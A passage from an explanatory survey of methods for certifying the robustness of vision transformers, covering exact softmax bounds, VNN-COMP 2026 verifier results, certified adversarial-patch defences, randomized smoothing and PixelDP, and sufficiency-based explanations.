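|---|---|---|---|
| Weights linked | 1.198 | 1.354 | 0.157 |
| Weights bounded separately | 1.041 | 1.511 | 0.470 |

The second range is three times as wide because it includes impossible cases in which both weights are high or both are low. The factor depends on the values. With 101 and 102 instead of 1 and 2, the true width would still be 0.157, but separate bounds would give a width of almost 32.

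*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) proved that the exact limits on the output are easy to calculate if the scores vary independently within their ranges. The lowest output always occurs when each score is at the top or bottom of its range. To find it, the verifier sorts the patches by value from lowest to highest, gives the first few their highest scores and the rest their lowest, and tries every possible dividing point. For the two patches above, the three candidates are 1.269, 1.198 and 1.269, so the exact lower limit is 1.198. For 197 tokens there are 198 candidates, whereas trying every combination of highest and lowest scores would require 2¹⁹⁷ calculations.

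They tested this on small attention models that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. When pixels could change by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, the share of correctly classified images with a certificate rose from 20.3% to 77.8% for a model with 16 patches. With all ten digits and changes of up to 0.02, it rose only from 3.3% to 12.9%. On randomly generated attention problems, the method proved 18% of cases with 4 tokens, 0.7% with 16 and none with 32 or more.

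Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also proved that no method can get tighter limits from the score ranges alone. To get tighter limits, a method must also account for the scores not being independent, since they share a query and depend on the same pixels as the values.

### Vision Transformers at VNN-COMP 2026

The annual VNN-COMP competition runs verifiers on the same problems, using hardware of equal cost. Its ViT benchmark has 200 cases, 100 for each of two models that sort 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 images into ten classes. In each case, the verifier has 100 seconds to prove that changing every pixel value by at most 1/255 cannot change the prediction.

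The models are tiny, with between 68,000 and 76,000 weights, less than a thousandth as many as ViT-B/16. One has two layers and 4 patches and is 59.8% accurate, and the other has three layers and 16 patches and is 62.2% accurate. Their designers replaced layer normalization with batch normalization, which is easy to bound because it multiplies and shifts by fixed numbers after training. Layer normalization is harder to bound because it divides by a standard deviation that changes with the image.

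| Verifier | Cases reported as proved |
|---|---|
| ACT | 200 |
| α,β-CROWN | 123 |
| Vibecheck | 111 |
| PyRAT | 70 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 |
| n2v | 20 |

ACT's perfect result calls for caution because the organizers do not check proofs. They penalize a claimed proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all images for which a strong attack found one. The designers warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. On two other benchmarks, ACT had 10 results marked incorrect, a category that covers missing counterexamples as well as false proofs. Other tools had found counterexamples in seven of these cases. ACT also proved only 35 of 200 cases on a ResNet benchmark where α,β-CROWN proved 127, so a sudden lead on Transformers would be surprising.

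The 123 cases proved by α,β-CROWN are better supported, but this tool also had one incorrect result elsewhere in the competition. Vibecheck had none, although its developers created it in two months with an AI coding tool. Rounding errors are another source of doubt. Le and Cao cite a 2025 benchmark designed to expose them, on which 3% of the verifiers' verdicts were wrong. According to Ladner and colleagues, a long-term goal for the competition is to have proofs that a separate program could check.

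### Comparison with convolutional networks

α,β-CROWN also handled much larger CNNs, as the next table shows. "Refuted" means that it found a counterexample.

| Models and dataset | Weights | Cases | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViTs, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ResNet, Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
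| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many weights as the larger ViT, yet α,β-CROWN proved every VGG-16 case. The results are not directly comparable, because the benchmarks differ. Some VGG-16 cases allow changes to all 150,528 values of the image, but others allow changes to only one pixel. The verifier also had an average of 20 minutes per VGG-16 case instead of 100 seconds. The designers of the ViT and ResNet benchmarks removed cases that a simple method could prove, so the success rates on those benchmarks describe difficult cases, not typical images. They also kept some ResNet cases with known counterexamples.

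A result for CNNs on CIFAR-10 is closer to a fair comparison. A seven-layer CNN was 83.5% accurate, and α,β-CROWN certified that it classified 66.0% of the 10,000 test images correctly and would still do so under changes of up to 2/255, twice the size allowed for the ViTs. But its developer had trained this network to be easy to verify, and gave the verifier up to 1,000 seconds per image. The competition has no figure for the ViTs over a full test set.

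Even networks with the same architecture can differ greatly in how many predictions a verifier can certify. Le and Cao trained ten small ResNets on handwritten digits, changing only the random seed. Accuracy averaged 99.47%, with a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points. For one size of change to the images, the verifier certified an average of 54.3% of them, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Comparing one ViT with one CNN therefore reveals little about their architectures, even if the verifier checks the same question for both. Verifiers can, however, handle some questions about CNNs of ordinary size, while the ViTs in the competition are still miniature models.

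### Hiding every position of an adversarial patch

An adversarial patch can completely change the pixels in one region, and bounds on the logits would be too loose to be useful for changes this large. Certified patch defences avoid the need for these bounds by hiding parts of the image and running the model normally.

An altered square of 32 × 32 pixels, about 2% of a 224 × 224 image, overlaps at most 3 × 3 tokens in ViT-B/16. A 3 × 3 block fits into the 14 × 14 token grid in (14 − 3 + 1)² = 144 positions. If the model runs once for each position with the block there hidden, at least one run hides the whole altered square, wherever it is.

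*PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2021) detects attacks by running the classifier repeatedly, each time hiding a different block of the image by preventing all other tokens from attending to it. Suppose all 144 runs classify a clean photograph as a stop sign, and an attacker then alters one square. The run that hides this square receives the same information as before, so it still returns "stop sign". The attacker may change the other 143 answers. If the system accepts only unanimous answers and otherwise raises an alarm, no such attack can make it accept a different class.

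On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues certified 67.1% of the images against squares of this size. They used an ordinary ViT with 81.8% accuracy and did not retrain it. The two figures differ because, for about 15% of clean images, the model is right but the runs give different predictions, so the system raises a false alarm.

The guarantee applies to images whose clean version produces a unanimous answer, but an operator cannot know whether an incoming image is clean. If hiding one block of a clean image already leads to a wrong class, an attacker could place the patch there and design it to make the other runs produce the same wrong class. Unanimity on an incoming image therefore does not prove that the answer is correct. The 67.1% figure estimates how often the guarantee would hold for similar images. *MRCert* (2026) addresses the harder problem of certifying images that may already contain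 a patch.

The proof would also work for a CNN or a Swin if a program painted over each block, because the hidden pixels could not influence that run. The architecture only affects how often the runs agree, so a ViT that recognizes an object despite missing patches has an advantage.

The ViT's advantage over the ResNet depends on the rule for accepting answers. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports that methods that require all runs to agree certified 64.9% of ImageNet images with a ViT and 55.9% with a ResNet. The paper's method, HiCert, can also certify images on which the runs disagree, and a threshold controls the tradeoff between certifying more images and raising fewer false alarms. HiCert certified more images with the ResNet (73.6%) than with the ViT (70.1%).

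### Recovering the right class

An alarm is enough if a person can take over, but some systems need the correct class even while under attack. A majority vote among the 144 runs would not guarantee the correct class, because the attacker might control 143 of them.

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, make the visible part small instead of the hidden part. Each run sees only a column 19 pixels wide, and the class with the most votes wins. An image of 224 pixels has 224 such columns, including those that wrap around the edge. An altered square of m pixels can touch at most Δ = m + b − 1 columns of width b, which is 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 here. In the worst case, the attacker takes 50 votes from the right class and gives them all to the runner-up, so the prediction is safe if

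votes for the winner > votes for the runner-up + 2Δ

If "cat" has 165 votes and "dog" has 59, the attacker can switch 50 votes and narrow the result to 115 against 109, but "cat" still wins. If the votes are 160 against 64, the same change could make the result 110 against 114, so the image gets no certificate.

A column 19 pixels wide usually touches only 28 of the 196 tokens, and the ViT can drop the rest, whereas a ResNet has to process the blank area. The table shows the results on ImageNet for squares of 32 by 32 pixels.

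| Model | Column width | Accuracy | Certified | Seconds per 1,024 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 19 | 51.5% | 18.3% | 149.5 |
| ViT-S | 19 | 63.5% | 31.6% | 14.0 |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 19 | 61.4% | 28.1% | 694.5 |
| ViT-B | 19 | 69.3% | 38.3% | 31.5 |
| ViT-B | 37 | 73.2% | 38.2% | 58.7 |

Salman and colleagues had trained all these models on such columns, so the training images for the ResNets were also mostly blank, but the ViTs still did better than ResNets of similar size. Starting a new column only every ten pixels cut ViT-B's time to 3.2 seconds and lowered its certified accuracy from 38.3% to 36.9%. An undefended ViT-B takes 0.95 seconds and is 81.8% accurate. The 38.3% is not directly comparable with PatchCensor's 67.1%, because recovering the right class is a stronger guarantee than raising an alarm.

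PatchCleanser, another recovery method, goes back to hiding small areas but hides two at a time. Suppose the model is right for every pair of hidden blocks. Under attack, at least one block covers the altered square, and the run that hides it returns the right class. If the runs disagree, the program takes each block whose result differs from the majority and repeats the test with a second block hidden as well. If the first block covers the altered square, all of these second runs return the right class. If the first run returned a wrong class, at least one second run hides the altered square and returns the right class instead, so the program can tell the right answer from the wrong ones.

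Using all pairs of the 144 blocks would take more than 10,000 runs, so practical versions use fewer, larger blocks. With 36 blocks, there are 36 single blocks and 630 pairs, or 666 runs. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) used this number when applying PatchCleanser to two CNNs for German traffic signs. With an ordinary ResNet-50, PatchCleanser certified only 4.8% of the images, because the network often misread signs with hidden areas. After the network was trained on such images, PatchCleanser certified 60.0%, and accuracy on clean images with the defence in place fell by 2.4 points. Before this training, the defence had been slightly worse against actual patches than no defence. The paper trained each network once and used only digital patches.

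### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing also avoids bounds on attention. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies them all and returns the most common class. A small change to the image hardly changes the distribution of noisy copies, so a class with a clear majority keeps it. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the prediction cannot change within the radius

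R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two most common classes and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.32. This is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squares of all changes. One pixel value could change by almost a third of its full range. If all 150,528 values changed equally, each could move by only about a fifth of a brightness step.

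The formula uses only the model's outputs, so it works for any ViT. But the certificate applies to the vote over noisy copies of the image, not to the model's answer on the original. The guarantee also holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%, because a program has to estimate the probabilities from a sample.

An earlier method, PixelDP, can add the noise inside the network instead. It borrows from differential privacy, which limits how much a change in the input can affect the probabilities of a random output. If E_k(x) is the average score of class k under noise, a mechanism with the privacy parameters ε and δ guarantees for every allowed change that

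E_k(x) ≤ e^ε E_k(x′) + δ

and the same with x and x′ exchanged. The class c therefore stays ahead of every other class k if E_c(x) > e^{2ε} E_k(x) + (1 + e^ε) δ. With ε = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and a runner-up at 0.20, the leading class needs an average score above 0.68.

Most tests of PixelDP used CNNs. In September 2026, Yan, Huang and colleagues applied it to a ViT in *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers*. PixelDP needs a limit on how much the layers before the noise can amplify a change in the input. Standard self-attention has no such limit that holds for all inputs, so they added the noise right after the patch embedding, which is linear. When they added it after the first attention block instead, the model learned to ignore the noise. Accuracy stayed the same at every noise level, but there was no certificate.

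When the noise was added in the right place, the ViTs could be trained with Gaussian noise. With Laplace noise, which has more extreme values, their accuracy fell to chance on every dataset, although Laplace noise had worked for CNNs. Yan and colleagues traced the failure to the rule that limits amplification for Laplace noise. The rule adds up the absolute weights of all filters at all positions, and a patch embedding has many large filters, so it made the weights about 123 times smaller than the rule for Gaussian noise would have. For the other two first layers they measured, the difference was 13 and 38 times. The smaller weights in the patch embedding reduced the image signal to about 4% of the noise.

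Using the Gaussian rule with Laplace noise made training work again but invalidated the original proof. The simplest way to repair the proof would have required about a hundred times as much noise. Yan and colleagues instead adapted a known result on Laplace noise, which gives

ε = S²/(2b²) + (S/b) √(2 ln(1/δ))

Here S limits the change in the patch embedding's output and b sets the strength of the noise. The formula does not include the number of values in the layer, so the certificate remains useful for a wide layer. It also applies to the repaired models without retraining. Gaussian noise is still the better choice, because Laplace noise needs a standard deviation 1.47 times as large for the same guarantee. Yan and colleagues also note that smoothing at the input gives tighter certificates of this kind. Their result matters more as a warning that a defence that is valid for both architectures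 can be useful for only one.

### Proving that a set of patches is enough

Verification can also produce explanations. Let S be a set of patches. S is provably sufficient if the prediction stays the same for every image x′ that satisfies

- x′_i = x_i for every pixel i in S, and
- |x′_i − x_i| ≤ r for every other pixel.

A provably sufficient set has to preserve the prediction under every allowed change to the rest of the image, whereas the minimal sets of Jiang, Khorram and Li had to preserve it under only one kind of blur. To find a small set, a program can start with all patches in S and try removing them one at a time. If the verifier proves that the prediction still cannot change, the patch stays out; otherwise it goes back into S. A ViT with 196 patches needs 196 of these checks. The result depends on the order, so if either of a cat's ears is enough, the program keeps the one it tests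 last.

The choice of r strongly affects what the explanation means. If the whole image has a certificate for r = 1/255, the program can release every patch, so the smallest sufficient set for that r is empty. If pixels outside the set may take any value, an attacker could paint a dog next to the cat, and the sufficient set may have to cover most of the image. Useful values of r lie in between, where the proofs are also hardest.

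Sampling is faster but unreliable. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) tested Anchors and SIS, two methods that try random changes to the remaining pixels, and found that at most 25% of their explanations were sufficient. The paper's method first tries to prove sufficiency on a smaller, simplified network, built so that any proof also holds for the original. If the proof fails, the method adds detail to the simplified network and tries again.

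Published proofs that a set of patches is sufficient to fix a prediction seem to cover only networks much smaller than commonly used ViTs. Each proof requires solving a verification problem like those at VNN-COMP. The two ViTs there have at most 76,000 weights and 16 patches, and the best-supported verifier still left 77 of the 200 cases undecided. For ViT-B/16, dropping tokens can show that the remaining ones are enough to keep the prediction when the others are absent, but not when the others have different content.

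A related approach proves claims about the mechanism instead of the input. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) extracts a small circuit from a Transformer and uses a solver to check whether the circuit makes the same decisions as a simple symbolic program for every input in a stated domain. The solver either confirms that it does or returns a counterexample. The paper does not try to verify a complete language model.

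### Stable predictions that rest on a shortcut

A certified prediction can still rely on a shortcut, and patch certificates could even favour a model like the one that distinguished sheep from goats by the ground. A block of 3 × 3 tokens hides less than 5% of the image, too little to hide a meadow, so the ground classifier would give the same prediction in nearly all of the 144 runs. A classifier that relies on the animal would lose its evidence whenever the block covered a small, distant goat. The classifier with the shortcut might therefore have the higher certified accuracy on photographs from the same source as the training data, where the ground usually matches the label.

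Certificates for changes in meaning would be more relevant to shortcuts, but they are harder to define. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) uses models that represent images and text as vectors in the same space. It moves an image's vector towards a description and calculates exactly where the predicted class changes. In one example, a picture of gyoza moved towards "triangular gyoza" kept its class for 77% of the way and was then classified as a samosa. The certificate covers only the path between vectors, and a real photograph of triangular gyoza might not lie on it.

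A sufficiency proof could rule out the shortcut for a given photograph by showing that the patches containing the sheep are enough for the model to predict "sheep", whatever ground surrounds them. The verifier would have to let every background pixel vary across all plausible kinds of ground. This is a far larger set of images than pixel changes of 1/255 produce, and even those changes leave many cases undecided for miniature ViTs.
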